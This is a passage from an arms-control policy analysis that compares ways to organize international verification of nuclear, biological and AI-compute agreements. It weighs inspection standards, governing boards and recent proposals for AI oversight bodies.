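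The nuclear visit would leave the agency nearly certain whether a violation had occurred. The biological visit would barely change the agency's initial estimate of 50%, mainly because so much of the evidence could have an innocent explanation. If better detectors raised a to 90%, finding evidence would still leave only a 75% chance of a violation. If better forensics instead cut f to 5%, that chance would rise to 92%. Biological inspectors would therefore gain more from ruling out innocent explanations than from using more sensitive instruments.

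In the nuclear case, the IAEA could report that the state had enriched uranium at an undeclared site. It made a similar finding in 2011, when it concluded that a building at Dair Alzour in Syria was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Israel had bombed the building in 2007 and Syria had cleared the site, but inspectors who visited in 2008 still found uranium particles there.

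In its biological report, the agency would probably state that the equipment and records did not fit the building's stated purpose, and leave governments to decide what that meant. In its AI report, it could be confident about the chips but less confident about what they had computed. If they had trained a model, the agency could not tell whether someone had already taken a copy. In all three domains, finding nothing would clear the building but would not rule out violations elsewhere in the country.

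### Four ways to organize the work

The simplest design is one inspectorate with one standard for all three domains. Its main advantage would be in inspecting states that combine their programs, as Iraq did, which AI may make more common. Scientists could design a virus with a model in one building and grow it in another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* says AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but judging whether it creates a real danger takes experts on weapons and conflict. Inspectors who worked together could connect the capability to the danger sooner. But bacteria and model weights have no usable threshold, so a standard based on quantities would leave out two of the five objects.

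A second possibility is one agency with separate technical divisions. This design suits the worked tip well, because the staff could follow the same steps for any of the three technologies until they reached the building, then hand over to specialists. A common intake office would be especially useful when nobody knows what a building is for. The electrician might have seen only heavy cables and guards, in which case three separate agencies could each assume that the tip belonged to another.

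The governing board would be the larger difficulty. Wasil and colleagues report that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board are for states with advanced nuclear technology. The OPCW has an elected council of 41 members, and MIRI's draft would start with a council of two. A board that satisfied the United States and China on AI would probably not satisfy the many countries that expect an equal voice on biology.

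Separate agencies could avoid this problem and still share services such as satellite images, trade data, sampling software and aircraft. The argument for this design is that these services are nearly the same whatever is being verified, while the secrets at risk vary greatly. A state could admit inspectors to its nuclear plants without accepting the same access to data centers that serve its whole economy.

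Some arms control agreements have relied on another organization's inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analyzed 99 verification arrangements in arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Of the 38 in agreements among several countries, eight (21%) used an existing outside body. But this doesn't show that inspectors can easily move between technologies. The treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, for example, rely on IAEA safeguards, so the inspectors still check nuclear material.

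Fully separate agencies could each work at the pace their domain requires and protect their own confidential information. They make most sense if the things being verified have almost nothing in common, and plutonium has less in common with bacteria than with chips. But separate agencies would duplicate a lot of work, and a small biological agency might not be able to afford good satellite analysis or permanent trade investigators.

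### One standard or several

The strongest argument against a common body is that it would need a single standard of assurance, which would be either too weak for nuclear material or unattainable for biology. Suppose the standard were a 90% chance of detecting the loss of enough material for one weapon. Nuclear inspectors could meet it at a store of plutonium cans by measuring a random sample, but biologists could not calculate their chance of detection, because a few cells might be enough for a weapon.

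The body could instead adopt a standard that biological inspections can meet, such as finding nothing at a site that seriously contradicts its declared purpose. A plutonium store might pass that test even if enough plutonium for a bomb were missing. Governments would then have less assurance about fissile material, which inspectors are best able to check.

AI adds the problem of speed, because the computation needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the mass of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three annually. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years. At that rate, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243 between conferences, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 to have the same effect, which is below the level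 at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring a run.

The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately when delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. AI inspectors would need a power like this, but nuclear states would have little reason to let an official change the significant quantities used in nuclear safeguards.

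Biology is also changing quickly. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) says diplomatic negotiation is too slow to keep up with innovation in chemistry and biology. But the biological ban has no numerical threshold, so faster progress mostly requires updating the lists of organisms and equipment that states must report.

Supporters of a common body can reply that a single agency can use different standards. The IAEA already sets different detection goals for different materials, and the conclusions it can draw about a country depend on the agreements in force there. The MIRI draft allows different methods at different data centers and gives foreign inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive ones.

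This reply defeats the argument against an agency with separate divisions, but not the argument against a single inspectorate with one standard. Even with separate divisions, a common board would have to divide its budget largely by political bargaining, because it would have no common measure for comparing 8 kg of plutonium with 5,000 chips or a flask of anthrax. The IAEA, by contrast, can compare a weakness at a reactor with one at an enrichment plant, because all its detection goals are based on how much material a bomb needs and how long a state would take to make one.

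When one body applies several standards, the public might also fail to notice that one is weak. The body might adopt a looser goal for biology, as the IAEA did for large reprocessing plants, while still calling all its work verification.

Governments have not yet decided what the standard should be for AI. Daley lists questions they would have to settle, including what size of undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability they must detect it, and how to count a run spread over several sites.

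The nuclear test ban talks show how opponents of an agreement can exploit the choice of a verification standard. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban emphasized the assumptions that most favored cheating, while supporters emphasized the practical difficulties. A common body could use the same procedure to test such claims in every domain, with independent experts and published error ranges, even if each domain set its own standard.

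### Current proposals

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 address a joint inspectorate for nuclear, biological and AI hazards. Findlay's older plan for a permanent UN body covering weapons of mass destruction comes closest, though his article for the Arms Control Association did not discuss AI. He gave a technical reason for the body, keeping the benefits of mixed teams, and an institutional one, keeping the UN's trained inspectors.

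In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. This would connect two of the domains without merging their inspectors, since the inspectors would use AI rather than inspect it. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* notes that parts of the speech were unscripted and may not have had the support of the relevant agencies. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, the plan is likely to meet the same political and technical obstacles as earlier diplomacy, but some uses of such a system are worth testing.

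The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article presents seven principles from a conference at Asilomar on how AI affects nuclear and biological risks. AI companies, governments and international organizations are meant to put them into practice, but the principles do not amount to a plan for joint inspections.

For biology alone, NTI recommends better information exchanges and an international assessment process modeled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies. It bases these recommendations on biotechnology's low distinguishability and high integration.

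Support for a dedicated AI body is much more common. Scher and colleagues would create one with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. Some of their reasons concern what is being verified, especially the need for AI specialists and fast changes to thresholds. Their choice of the United States and China as the first council members is openly political, because no agreement would work without them. The council would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would also run their own verification efforts, which is meant to compensate for this.

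Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a new organization and oppose giving the work to the IAEA, mostly because of what would be inspected. Computing clusters are dual use, and AI capabilities evolve in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures. The new organization would borrow the OPCW's way of working with industry and add continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally.

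That last reason applies to any weapon, so it doesn't favor a dedicated AI body over a common one. Chennery and colleagues found that international institutions ran 9 of the 13 challenge arrangements in their data, but only 21% of all arrangements. The numbers are small and describe what treaties provided for, not how well the inspections worked. The team recommends bilateral agreements in the near term, under which governments oversee AI laboratories, with an international AI inspectorate as a long-term goal.

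OpenAI has backed a global AI body led by the United States and including China, The Express Tribune (2026) reported in May, citing Bloomberg. The body would reportedly coordinate safety, standards and oversight among leading governments, so the case for it was mainly political. Guterres also proposed AI-specific arrangements in his November speech to the Security Council. According to Xinhua, he wanted governments to build cooperation through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel on AI. He cited nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as industries that had earned trust because governments held their makers to account.

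A 2024 article in Lawfare described plans to confine certain advanced AI research to a secure international facility and prohibit it everywhere else. Inspectors would have to search for unauthorized projects, as they do for secret nuclear plants, but would not have to distinguish permitted from prohibited versions of that research at many private sites.

Others would start with something smaller than a treaty organization. Krawec suggests a research program on AI verification inside an existing body, possibly the Global Partnership for AI at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Baker recommends an incomplete verification system whose powers governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. The nuclear record supports this approach, since Baker finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and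 later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.
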